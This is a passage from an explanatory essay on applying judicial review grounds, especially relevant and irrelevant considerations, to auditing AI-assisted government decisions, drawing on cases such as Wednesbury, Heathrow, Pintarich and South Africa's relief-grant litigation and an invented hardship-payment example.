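# Auditing AI decisions against legal standards for relevant and irrelevant considerations

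## How courts review discretion, and where AI enters

Judicial review is the procedure in which a court checks whether a public body made a decision lawfully. The court asks whether the official considered what the law required, disregarded what it forbade, used the power for the purpose the legislature intended, and reasoned coherently. It does not ask whether the decision was the best one available. Courts have applied these tests to ministers, councils and agencies for generations. Public bodies now make some of their decisions with AI systems, or have a person decide after seeing an AI system's output. Lawyers have begun to ask whether the tests still work for these decisions, and whether someone other than a court could apply them too.

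### Why the law gives officials a choice

Discretion is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes. Legislatures grant it because they cannot foresee every case. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, quotes the textbook explanation that there are "far too many matters that cannot be decided in advance". No statute could list every fact that bears on whether a visa applicant is of good character, or on which security category suits a prisoner, so Parliament names a person or body and leaves the judgment to them.

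A power gives an official a choice that a duty does not, but it always has limits, even where the Act appears to set none. According to *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the UK government's guide to administrative law for civil servants, officials must still use a power reasonably and for its purpose, and must take account of relevant factors and no irrelevant ones. Courts enforce these limits but generally will not make the choice themselves, since Parliament gave it to somebody else. A court that finds an error will usually "quash" the decision, which means treating it as if it had never been made, and send the matter back to the same body to decide again.

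Unlike a court conducting judicial review, a body hearing an appeal on the merits can decide whether the decision was right and replace it with its own. A claimant who wins a judicial review can still receive the same decision again, made lawfully the second time. A foolish decision can survive review if it was lawful, and a correct one can be overturned if it was not. For example, a licensing officer who refuses a man a licence out of a private grudge acts unlawfully even if the man was unfit to hold it. This distinction matters for AI because developers usually report a system's quality as a rate of correct outputs. A high rate is good evidence that the system's decisions are right on the merits, but much weaker evidence that any given decision rested on lawful grounds.

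### A cinema in Wednesbury

Much of the English vocabulary for reviewing discretion comes from the Court of Appeal's decision in *Associated Provincial Picture Houses Ltd v Wednesbury Corporation* (1947). A company owned a cinema in Wednesbury, a town in the English Midlands, and wanted to open it on Sundays. The Sunday Entertainments Act 1932 let the borough council license this, subject to such conditions as it thought fit. The council granted the licence on condition that the cinema admit no child under fifteen, with or without an adult. The company asked for a declaration that the condition was unlawful. Its barrister argued that the ban was unreasonable, or at least that the council should have exempted children who came with a parent. The trial judge rejected the claim, as did three judges in the Court of Appeal.

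Lord Greene, who gave the only full judgment, observed that lawyers used the word "unreasonable" in two senses. In the broad sense, an official acts unreasonably by getting the law wrong, ignoring required considerations, or taking irrelevant ones into account. In the narrow sense, the decision itself is "so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could ever have come to it". His example, taken from an earlier case, was a teacher sacked for having red hair. It fits both senses, since hair colour is irrelevant and dismissal for it is absurd, and Lord Greene acknowledged that "all these things run into one another".

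The company lost because its barrister had not suggested that the council considered anything irrelevant. Children's health and morals were plainly a proper concern for a licensing council. The company could then win only by showing that the decision was unreasonable in the narrow sense, which required "something overwhelming". Lord Greene thought that honest people disagreed about children and Sunday cinema and that Parliament had left the council to settle the disagreement. He did not hold that the council was right.

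In his closing summary, the court first examines what the council took into account and what it neglected. Only if the council passes that test does the court ask whether the result is one that no reasonable authority could have reached. This resembles an audit that checks the inputs and then checks the output less strictly. Lee (2022), in *Wednesbury’s 75th Anniversary*, recalls that the New Zealand judge Lord Cooke thought the decision "retrogressive", and later courts have substantially reworked the narrow sense of unreasonableness.

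### The grounds, and what different countries call them

A ground of review is a kind of legal error for which a court may set a decision aside. The main ones in English law are these:

- The official ignored a mandatory consideration or relied on a prohibited one. (Many other factors are optional, and the official may weigh them or leave them out.)
- The official used the power for an improper purpose, meaning an end other than those for which the legislature granted it.
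- The decision was irrational: no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it, or the reasoning had a serious flaw.
- The official "fettered" the discretion by applying a policy so rigidly that the individual case never got a hearing.
- The official handed the decision to somebody, or something, with no authority to take it.
- The procedure was unfair, for instance because the official had a stake in the result.
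- The official gave no adequate reasons where the law demanded them. There is no general duty to give reasons in English law, though statute or fairness often creates one.

Errors of relevance, purpose and rationality are errors in the reasoning itself, so they are the obvious ones to look for when examining how an AI system reaches its outputs.

English lawyers usually group the grounds of review under illegality, irrationality and procedural impropriety, and add proportionality in some cases, mainly those about human rights. Australian courts speak of "jurisdictional error", an error serious enough that the official had no authority to decide as they did. *The adequacy of judicial review* (Johnson and Harradine, 2024) lists familiar examples from a High Court judgment of the same year, most of which were already recognised in Lord Greene's time: ignoring relevant material, relying on irrelevant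 material, asking the wrong question and exceeding the bounds of reasonableness. In Canada, since the Supreme Court's *Vavilov* judgment of 2019, courts normally ask only whether the decision was reasonable, and judge this by reading the official's reasons closely against the facts and the law.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, American judges set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious". This includes action where the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes American review as a system of records, reasons and disclosure, in which judges who reach the substance of a decision often ask whether the agency's conclusion is plausible, not whether it is correct. EU courts look for a "manifest error of assessment"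 or a "misuse of powers", and also check that the institution carefully examined all the relevant aspects of the case. Although these tests have different names, courts applying any of them ask which factors the official considered.

### What the court sees and what it can order

According to Chambers' *Public & Administrative Law & Judicial Review 2026* (2026), a practitioners' guide, evidence in English judicial review is in writing by default, judges allow cross-examination only exceptionally, and the ordinary rules on handing over documents do not apply. Instead, each party owes a duty of candour, which requires it to conduct the case "with all the cards face upwards on the table" and explain even the documents that hurt it. Claimants must act quickly, within three months at most unless the judge extends the time. An American court works from the administrative record, which is the material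 the agency had before it, and the reasons the agency gave at the time. In both systems the judge relies largely on the official's own account of the decision, which is a serious limit when the official cannot explain what a piece of software did.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (2025) lists the remedies an English judge can grant, which include injunctions and damages. A quashing order cancels the decision, a mandatory order compels the body to act, a prohibiting order forbids it to act, and a declaration states the legal position. The Welsh Government noted in *Making good decisions* (2021) that all these remedies are discretionary. A judge may refuse one if the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error, which lawyers call the question of materiality. Sales raises a difficulty peculiar to automation,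 which is that one flawed system may have produced many unlawful decisions before anybody sued. He suggests that courts may have to write orders that give the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system instead of scrapping it.

### Three kinds of system, and the job each one does

"AI" here covers very different kinds of system. A fixed-rule system follows instructions that people wrote, so anyone who has the rules can see which facts count. Sales gives the example of a computerised decision tree that takes an official through a decision in stages. He classes it as automation but not as AI.

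A scoring system gives each case a number or a risk band, usually based on statistics from past cases. The Home Office, for example, once graded visa applications by risk. The list of inputs may be clear, but if the software has learned its own patterns, even its designers may be unable to explain why a feature has the weight it does.

A language model produces text in reply to a prompt and has no fixed list of inputs. An official can give it a whole case file, and anything in the file, even a surname or a turn of phrase, may affect the output. Many language models also write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. It reads much like the reasons an official might give, which could mislead a reader into trusting it as an explanation of the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it matches what actually drives the answer.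 Whether it does is a factual question, and fluent writing is not enough to show that it does.

An AI system may make a decision with no meaningful human involvement, recommend one for a person to accept or reject, or summarise the material for a person who then decides. Even when the system only summarises, an official who reads nothing but the summary cannot weigh anything missing from it.

The AI's role also affects the legal position. Sales thinks that an authority's powers may not be a significant issue while an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid. An authority that takes people out of individual cases has to ask whether it has the legal power to decide that way. In *Pintarich* (2018), Australia's Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter from the tax authorities was not a "decision" under the main judicial review statute, because it involved no mental process of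 reaching a conclusion. Without a decision, there is nothing to review under that statute, and Johnson and Harradine rate challengers' prospects under it as poor. However, legislatures increasingly pass provisions that treat a computer's output as an official's decision.

Staff cuts may push more work towards full automation. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported that Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Agriculture Department, told a conference that government no longer had the resources to keep a person in the loop. Rojas was talking mainly about networks and IT tools, so this is weak evidence about benefits or visas, although the budget argument would apply equally to a benefits office. An official from the US border agency at the same event wanted to keep humans in the loop.

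### How much government uses AI

The most detailed public count comes from the United States, where federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025 and rated 445 of them, about 12%, as "high-impact". *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees it. Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of the 445, including a tool that summarises clinical data, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

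Estimates of the growth in reported federal AI uses vary with the starting point. GovExec put the rise since 2024 at 105%, from a base of 1,757. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from Brookings, a Washington research institute, puts it at 69%, which implies a base of roughly 2,130. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the increase probably reflected both new uses and better reporting, and also pointed to NASA.

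The total can overstate or understate how many automated systems affect people. Where agencies gave the information, nearly 60% of uses were still in a pilot or earlier stage, so many of them affect nobody yet. But the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and OMB's definition of AI excludes systems that run only on human-written rules, so an agency can use a rule-based benefits calculator to refuse someone money without listing it in the inventory.

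Whether an AI use is labeled high-impact also depends on the agency's own judgment of the system's role. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had downgraded since 2024, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency explained that the output did not form the principal basis for a decision. Even among the high-impact uses already in operation, more than 85% lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

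Britain has no equivalent number. Murray (2026) conceded in *Government Departments*, a minister's written answer to a parliamentary question, that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. A public register of algorithmic tools held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The government had made registration compulsory for its departments and was working through a backlog, so the increase is poor evidence of how fast use of the tools grew.

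### Two claims to keep apart

An audit is a structured examination of a system, or of its decisions, against a stated standard. Unlike a court, an auditor can act without waiting for someone to sue, and can run a system on thousands of test cases. But auditors lack an agreed standard for reasoning. US agencies already have to test high-impact AI before they deploy it, if necessary by querying a vendor's service and observing the outputs. Those tests focus on expected real-world results, so they can miss a system that gets good results for bad reasons.

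The grounds of review are a candidate for the missing standard. The legal claim that these grounds already bind public bodies that use AI is easily confused with the proposal that they would make good audit standards for AI reasoning in general, whoever runs the system and whatever it does.

There are good reasons to accept the legal claim. A council keeps its obligations whatever tools it buys, and Sales thinks judicial review has in some respects "ready-made tools" for automated decisions, but warns that it will not be a complete answer. The claim is strongest where an official decides with AI help. It is weaker for full automation, because of cases like *Pintarich* and the doubt about legal power. In either setting, a ground of review is of little use to a claimant who cannot prove what the system did.

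Even if the legal claim is entirely right, the audit proposal does not follow from it. Caputo goes some way towards the proposal with a doctrine of "deference to audit", under which American courts would check that agencies had audited their AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. But those standards are not the grounds of review, so the doctrine gives courts a role in auditing without showing that anyone can measure relevance or purpose inside a model.

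A harder problem is finding a source that establishes which considerations are relevant. The judges in *Wednesbury* could tell relevant considerations from irrelevant ones because they had an Act to read. Apart from discrimination law and similar rules, no such Act covers a retailer's pricing model or a software agent running errands for its owner. Lord Greene also left the council wide room for error because Parliament, through the Act, had chosen the council to make the decision. No legislature has chosen a vendor's model in that way, so an auditor might reasonably ask the courts' questions without being as lenient, at least when judging outcomes.

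## Relevant, irrelevant and optional considerations

Judges who review a decision for relevance sort considerations into three classes. Officials must take mandatory considerations into account and must disregard prohibited ones. They may use or ignore optional considerations, provided the choice is rational. Much of the information in a case file is optional, so people who complain that an official overlooked a fact often lose, even when it would have been sensible to consider it.

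### How judges sort the factors

Some Acts list every relevant factor, but more often an Act names a few and the judge infers the rest from the Act's subject and purpose. New Zealand's *National Development Act 1979* let the government fast-track the approval of large projects. To do so, ministers had to judge that a project was a major work likely to be in the national interest, and that it was essential for purposes such as developing the country's resources, energy self-sufficiency or exports.

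In *CREEDNZ Inc v Governor-General* (1981), opponents of a smelter argued unsuccessfully that ministers had fast-tracked it without weighing relevant considerations. Justice Cooke held that a court can intervene over a missed factor only if the Act "expressly or impliedly identifies" it as one that officials must consider. It is not enough that the factor was a proper one, or that most people, including judges, would have considered it. He added that some matters are "so obviously material to a decision on a particular project" that ministers must consider them anyway. Australia's High Court took a similar approach five years later in *Peko-Wallsend*. According to the case database vLex, an English court has since credited Cooke with the three classes.

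Acts seldom name the factors they forbid, so judges usually identify them by asking what the power is for. A dispute about a supermarket shows how much freedom a decision-maker has over the other factors. Tesco wanted to build a store in Witney and offered £6.6 million for a new road to relieve the town's traffic. The minister refused permission, and Tesco complained that he had ignored its offer. In *Tesco Stores Limited v. Secretary of State for the Environment and Others* (1995), the House of Lords found that he had considered the offer and given it little weight, as he was free to do. Lord Hoffmann went further and said that a planning authority with rational planning grounds for giving a factor no weight "is entitled to ignore it".

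In the second dispute, the council in Wolverhampton wanted to take land from Sainsbury's by compulsory purchase and help Tesco build on it. Tesco had promised to help restore a listed building elsewhere. In *Sainsbury's Supermarkets Ltd v Wolverhampton City Council* (2010), the Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the council could not let this promise affect its decision. The restoration had no connection with the land or its development, whereas the road in Witney was connected with the proposed store because shoppers would drive on it.

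Under these cases, the judge decides whether a factor is relevant, because that is a question of law, but the official decides how much weight to give it, within the bounds of rationality.

### The Heathrow case and the optional class

The leading English statement on optional factors is the UK Supreme Court's *R (Friends of the Earth Ltd) v Heathrow Airport Ltd* (2020). In 2018 the Transport Secretary adopted a policy supporting a third runway at Heathrow. The Planning Act 2008 required him to have regard to the desirability of mitigating climate change, but did not mention the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. Campaigners argued that he had to consider the treaty anyway. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed its decision.

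The UK Supreme Court described two ways in which an official can lawfully leave an optional factor out of a decision. First, the official may never think of it. This is lawful unless the factor was so obviously material that no reasonable official could have missed it, in which case the omission is *Wednesbury* unreasonable in the narrow sense. Officials need not consider and reject everything that might conceivably be relevant. Second, the official may consider the factor and rationally give it no weight.

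The judges put the Transport Secretary in the latter position. His staff had followed advice from the Committee on Climate Change, an independent expert body, that Britain's existing carbon targets could be compatible with the goals of the Paris Agreement. The treaty also gave him no reason to prefer one airport scheme to another, since all three had broadly similar emissions. The judges declined to decide whether he would have broken the law by never considering the treaty, and said the issue was not straightforward.

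If a factor has no effect on a system's recommendations, an auditor cannot tell from inputs and outputs alone whether the designers considered it. They may have considered it and had a rational ground for giving it no weight, which under *Tesco* can be lawful even for a factor they had to consider. It is also possible that nobody thought of it. The auditor therefore also needs the design records.

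### The American version

An American agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, and which factors those are depends heavily on the wording of the particular section. In *Whitman v American Trucking* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not consider cost when it set national air-quality standards, because the section required it to protect public health and did not mention cost. In *Michigan v EPA* (2015), the court held that the agency had to consider cost before finding it "appropriate and necessary" to regulate certain emissions from power plants. Both powers come from the Clean Air Act, so an auditor needs a separate list of factors for each power rather than one for the whole agency or Act.

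American courts have not forbidden agencies to consider everything that Congress failed to mention, though a literal reading of the American rule might suggest that they should. In *Entergy v Riverkeeper* (2009), the Supreme Court let the agency weigh costs and benefits in regulating power-plant cooling systems. The relevant section did not mention such a comparison, so the Court in effect treated cost as optional there.

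The American rule on omissions is probably stricter than the English one, because an aspect of a problem can be important even if a reasonable official could have left it out.

### Four questions for AI-assisted decisions

Sales describes two ways an official using AI can make an error of relevance. An official who follows the system's output and looks at nothing else may miss a mandatory consideration. An official who uses the output for a decision it was never meant to support may rely on an irrelevant consideration. For example, a council might treat a score built to predict late rent as a measure of hardship. The council could answer that the score was an optional factor, but it would then have to show that using it was rational.

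Sales thinks courts should examine whether the human decision-maker considered four matters in particular, a list he takes from a 2018 article by the legal scholar Marion Oswald:

1. Do the system's inputs have an explainable and justifiable link to the purpose of the decision?
2. How accurate is the system in live use?
3. How important to the decision are the factors that the system leaves out?
4. How uncertain is the causal relationship between the inputs and the prediction?

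A judge in 1947 would have recognised the questions about inputs and missing factors. The questions about accuracy and causation are newer, because they concern how far an official should trust relevant evidence. An auditor is better placed than a judge to answer these newer questions because they require data on many cases. All four questions assume that a person is making the decision. If no person looks at individual cases, somebody has to answer the questions when the authority designs or buys the system, and again as conditions change.

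Older legislation poses a further difficulty, because when Parliament listed the factors an official must consider, it usually had no thought of automated decisions. English courts treat an Act as "always speaking", so they apply its words to things that did not exist when Parliament passed it. Sales suggests that judges will also have to ask why Parliament chose the factors. If it wanted consistent outcomes, feeding the factors into software may cause no problem, but if it was concerned with fairness, dignity or morality, a system is unlikely to treat the factors as relevant in the way Parliament meant. He would prefer Parliament to give guidance but doubts that it will find the time, so courts will have to work out the answers case by case.

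### South Africa's relief grant

In a South African case, software replaced a legal factor with something easier to measure. In May 2020 the government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant for adults who could not support themselves during the pandemic. It now pays 370 rand a month, about US$23, to some eight million people. The regulations require applicants to have "insufficient means", defined as not receiving "income or financial support", with a threshold of 624 rand a month.

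People could apply only online. The social security agency then checked their names against government databases, including those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and ran an automated check with their banks. The bank check counted all money paid into an account that month as income. If the total exceeded 624 rand, the agency refused the grant. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) points out that a deposit might have been a loan, or money the applicant was holding for someone else. A woman with no earnings who received 700 rand to pass on to her sister would have failed the check.

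Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court judge, Twala (2025), began by holding that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other money that a person receives regularly, benefits from and has a legal right to. On that reading, the bank check made two errors of relevance. It counted gifts and one-off payments, which have no bearing on eligibility, and it ignored where money came from, how regularly it arrived and whether the applicant had a right to it.

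The databases were also unreliable, as both sides accepted, because people stayed on them after they had stopped studying or claiming insurance. The campaigners cited 2021 research suggesting that the system wrongly rejected about 35% of eligible applicants, some 4.5 million out of 13 million. That estimate predates the regulations in the case, so it is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, and Wits University attributes the drop to the new digital process. But the government cut the income threshold from 595 to 350 rand in the same month, which must explain part of it.

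Twala struck down the regulations so far as they authorised the database and bank checks. He also removed a rule that stopped rejected applicants from submitting new evidence on appeal, after the government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. However, he upheld two questions on the application form that the campaigners had called irrelevant, including one that asked how much money the applicant had received in the past month, gifts included. Twala thought the questions legitimate because the agency could collect the information and then disregard whatever was not income or financial support. This distinction is useful for AI systems that read a whole case file, because the error lies in relying on irrelevant information rather than in holding it.

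The case needs some care as a precedent on relevance. Twala relied on the constitutional rights to equality and social security, and his finding that the government kept the checks partly to save money concerns purpose. The bank check also applied a fixed rule, so it was not AI in the sense of a system that learns, and anyone who knew the rule could see the mistake. A scoring system could learn to treat deposits in much the same way without anyone writing the rule down. Sales's questions would help with either system because they direct attention to the weak link between a deposit and a person's ability to support themselves.

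The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reported the arguments. Counsel for the Treasury said any system handling millions of applications needs safeguards and "some compromises have to be made". Counsel for the agency said there were about 15 million people on the system, and replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". Applicants whom the databases wrongly excluded could appeal. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, replied that a government that wants fewer beneficiaries should change the eligibility criteria openly.

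The disagreement is over whether an agency may replace the legal test with an easier one and leave applicants to correct the errors. The agency argues from scale, and nobody can interview 15 million people every month. That is a much stronger reason to automate than to use this particular check, because software could at least distinguish a single deposit from a regular one, or ask the applicant about a payment before refusing the grant. The court had not given judgment by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*), so Twala's ruling may not be final.

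### Turning a statute into a list

An invented example shows how an auditor could use the three classes. Suppose Parliament passes a short Hardship Payments Act:

> 1. A council may make a hardship payment to a resident who cannot meet essential living costs because of a sudden loss of income.
> 2. In deciding whether to pay, and how much, the council must have regard to (a) the household's income and savings, (b) the needs of any child in the household, and (c) the applicant's explanation of the loss of income.
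> 3. The council must not have regard to any earlier application for a hardship payment.

Dana, a resident, lost her warehouse job three weeks ago. She has £140 in savings and a six-year-old son with asthma, and her landlord will evict them on Friday. The council refused an earlier application from her last year. It now gives her file to a language model, which recommends whether to pay and how much. An official then decides.

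Before examining the model, the auditor and a lawyer go through the Act and the kinds of fact that turn up in such files. They produce this table:

| Factor | Class | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Household income and savings | Mandatory | Section 2(a) |
| Needs of any child in the household | Mandatory | Section 2(b) |
| Applicant's explanation of the loss of income | Mandatory | Section 2(c) |
| Imminent eviction | Mandatory | Implied: housing is an essential cost, and no reasonable official would overlook this |
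| Earlier application for a payment | Prohibited | Section 3 |
| Ethnicity | Prohibited | Discrimination law, outside the Act |
| Past complaints about the council | Prohibited | Implied from the purpose: no bearing on need |
| Spelling and grammar in the application | Prohibited | Implied from the purpose: no bearing on need |
| Help available from relatives | Optional | The Act does not mention it, and reasonable officials could differ |
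| Money left in the council's hardship fund | Optional | The council "may" pay, so it can consider its budget |
| Postcode | Optional | Acceptable for confirming residence, but not as a proxy for ethnicity |
| A holiday taken before the job loss | Disputed | Perhaps relevant to why she cannot pay, perhaps only a judgment on how she lives |

The basis column lets others check or challenge an entry. It also shows which entries are safest. Nobody could sensibly dispute the entries that come straight from sections 2 and 3, whereas the implied ones depend on an argument about purpose that a court might reject.

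Each class calls for a different check. For a mandatory factor, the auditor first checks whether the information reaches the model and the official. If the application form has no space for a child's needs, and nobody asks about them later, the process is defective before the model runs. For a prohibited factor, the auditor checks whether it influences the recommendation. The council would be wise to remove the refusal from Dana's file, since the model has no lawful use for it, but its presence does not prove an error, just as the question about gifts did not in South Africa. The system may use or ignore an optional factor, and fails only if its treatment of that factor is irrational. The auditor cannot fail the model merely for giving Dana's savings more weight than her son's asthma, because the Act leaves weight to the council.

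For the last row, it is better to report that the model responds to holidays and let the council take legal advice. An auditor who forced every factor into one of the three classes would be settling legal questions without the authority to do so.

### When the Act gives little to go on

The invented Act has a clear purpose and lists both relevant and irrelevant considerations. Many real Acts give much less guidance. The council in Wednesbury could impose whatever conditions it thought fit, and New Zealand's ministers had to judge the national interest. The Environmental Law Foundation's *When is a policy not a policy*, a commentary on the Heathrow ruling, calls "sustainable development", a central concept in the Planning Act, "a weasel phrase". Senior judges also disagree about what such laws require. The Supreme Court split four to three over Tesco's promise in Wolverhampton, and the Court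 of Appeal and the Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions on the Paris Agreement. An auditor using a table is unlikely to settle whether a factor counts if judges who have heard days of argument cannot agree.

Courts have never needed a complete list. Under Cooke's approach, a factor is mandatory only if the Act identifies it, expressly or by implication, or if it is too obvious to miss. Less certain factors are usually optional, so the official can choose whether to consider them. An auditor can likewise test only the clear cases. Dana's ethnicity is a prohibited consideration even if the status of her holiday is in doubt. Even a very broad power has some clear cases, as Lord Greene's example of the red-haired teacher shows.

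The broader an Act, the more factors are optional, and an AI system can base most of its decisions on those. An audit for relevant and irrelevant considerations therefore leaves a lot unchecked. Suppose a council's model refuses nearly every applicant who has a relative living nearby. If that factor is optional, the council decides how much weight to give it, so the model passes unless the result is irrational. A single official with that habit would affect one caseload, but a model would apply it to every applicant in the area, possibly without anyone at the council having chosen it.

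The council could narrow this gap by publishing a policy on which optional factors count and roughly how much. The auditor could then test the model against the policy. Officials would still have to depart from the policy in unusual cases, or they would fetter their discretion, and a model decision that departed from it would not necessarily breach the Act.

In a lawsuit, the claimant identifies the factor that the official supposedly missed or misused, and the judge has to classify only that one. An auditor examining a language model has no claimant to identify the factor, and the model may respond to features of a file that no lawyer would think to put in a table, such as the length of Dana's letter or the order of her documents.

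## What it means to take something into account

Once a lawyer has classed a factor as mandatory or prohibited, somebody still has to say what counts as considering it. Take Dana's eviction, due on Friday, in the invented hardship case. If the council says that it considered the eviction, it could mean any of four things:

- Availability: the eviction notice was in the file that reached the model or the official.
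- Influence: the notice affected the recommendation.
- Weight: the notice counted for as much as it should have.
- Understanding: somebody grasped that losing her home on Friday is a reason to pay Dana, and to pay her soon.

Having information, understanding it and being influenced by it are different things, and one can occur without the others. A notice can sit in a file that nobody opens. If Dana writes that her landlord has called off the eviction, a model might still recommend a larger payment because the word "eviction" appears in her letter, so the letter influences the result without being understood. An official can also understand the notice and still refuse Dana because her sister has offered the family a room.

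### What courts require of an official

Some Australian judgments require officials to engage in an "active intellectual process", or to give a matter "proper, genuine and realistic consideration". The High Court of Australia examined both phrases in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022). The government had cancelled a South Sudanese man's visa after a court sentenced him to twelve months in prison for assault. He asked for it back, writing that he would face torture and death if Australia returned him. The official who refused his request noted these claims but did not decide whether they were right, because the man could still apply for a separate protection visa.

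Four of the seven judges, in a joint judgment, held that the official had to "read, identify, understand and evaluate" what the man had written. The official had to think about his facts and arguments and appreciate who was making them. The effort required depends on how long, clear and relevant the submissions are. The man lost because the official's written reasons showed that the official had read his claims and identified the issue they raised, and the law allowed the official to leave that issue to the protection visa process. The decision was therefore lawful even though his fear of being killed did not affect the result.

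The judges feared that the two Australian phrases could become "a kind of general warrant" for courts to examine the merits, since a judge who dislikes a decision can always say that the consideration was not genuine. But the judges kept the rule that an official who ignores or misunderstands relevant material, or a clearly made argument, may have acted unlawfully.

Material that an official must consider has to be available to the official, but availability is not enough. The official must also understand it, at least in a modest sense. It need not influence the outcome, and the official decides how much weight to give it, as in *Tesco*. A prohibited factor, by contrast, must not influence the decision. In *Twala*, South Africa's social security agency could therefore ask about gifts so long as it then disregarded them. Testing only for influence is the right way to audit prohibited factors,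 but it is incomplete for mandatory ones.

### The argument that a machine cannot consider anything

If consideration requires understanding, an AI system may be incapable of it. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A duty to consider a matter is a duty to understand it as a reason for or against a decision.
2. Understanding something as a reason requires a mental process.
3. An AI system has no mental processes.
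4. Therefore an AI system cannot consider anything, and an authority that leaves a decision entirely to one breaches every duty to consider that applies to it.

*Plaintiff M1/2021* supports the first premise, that considering a matter requires understanding it, but only for matters a decision-maker must consider. A prohibited factor can distort an output without anything understanding it. If the premise applied to prohibited factors too, an authority could defend a racist model by arguing that a machine cannot consider anything, including ethnicity, and courts are unlikely to accept that argument.

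The usual authority for the second premise is *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax case in the Federal Court of Australia. Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including about $335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the tax office to waive. An officer spoke to both men and then typed some details into a template. A computer used the template to produce a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, including interest. The officer never read the letter. Relying on it, Pintarich borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that it had not yet decided whether to waive the interest.

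Two of the three judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, waived nearly all the interest, but they still ruled against Pintarich. In their view, a decision to waive interest requires both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act expressing it. The officer had not reached a conclusion, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority. The High Court declined to hear an appeal, and according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*, the tax office has since endorsed the majority's approach.

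The case is weaker authority on AI than its reputation suggests. It concerned a clerical mistake by a person, and the majority called the circumstances unusual. The judges were deciding whether anybody had used a power in the tax legislation, and they found the cases on Australia's main judicial review statute of little help, so the ruling applies to that statute only by inference. They also accepted that their account of a decision might not suit every issue. In an earlier case, for example, two organisers applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The council refused one application by granting the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal.

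Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that a decision usually involves a mental process but that this expectation may be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise an official could disown a letter by pointing to private thoughts the recipient could not have known. He also doubted the majority's assurance that such cases would be rare, given how much officials now depend on automated systems.

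Kerr has the better argument about whether a decision exists, because people who receive official letters have to act on them. But his view is compatible with most of the second premise. An automated refusal can be a decision and still be unlawful because nobody considered what the statute required. Calling it a decision helps the claimant, who then has something to challenge.

The third premise is true of a fixed-rule system. For language models it is disputed, and a judge deciding a case about a hardship payment will not want to settle the dispute and may not have to. Huggins (2021) observes that courts have emphasised a *human* mental process, while many automated decisions involve little or no human input. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) still lists the need for human cognition among the novel questions that automation raises. If the law does require a human mind, the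 third premise can instead be that an AI system is not the person to whom the legislature gave the duty, which is true whatever happens inside the model.

This version is harder to answer, but it concerns who holds a power, not what machines can do, and a legislature can change who holds the power. Kerr pointed to Australia's *Business Names Registration Act 2011*, which lets a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own. Under such a provision, the program's output counts as a decision, but it is less clear that the provision also discharges a duty to consider an applicant's letter. The argument does not undermine a decision that a person makes with AI help, provided that the person does the considering.

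### Whether influence is enough

An auditor might reply that this doesn't matter, because nobody can see inside an official's head either. In *Plaintiff M1/2021*, the judges inferred what the official had done from a written record. On this view, Dana needs a process in which her eviction can affect the decision, and the auditor can check that by changing the fact and running the model again.

This reply is sound for prohibited factors, but it fails for mandatory ones because influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for consideration. The Australian official lawfully considered claims that had no influence on the result. A factor can also influence a result in a way that nobody would call consideration. Kevin De Liban, a legal aid lawyer who challenged Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care, said that catching pneumonia could reduce a patient's hours because it moved the patient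 into a different category. Brant Fries, who led the algorithm's design, denied this. If De Liban was right, the illness influenced the decision in the wrong direction.

A better functional test is to vary the case in many ways and check how the model responds. The auditor could bring Dana's eviction forward, have the landlord withdraw it, or move the word "eviction" into a sentence about her neighbour. If the model responds sensibly to many such changes, its responses show much of what a judge looks for in an official's reasons, and the auditor can report that it handles evictions well. But if the Act requires a person to have regard to Dana's explanation, these results do not show that the council met its duty under section 2(c).

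### Facts that go unused, or never arrive

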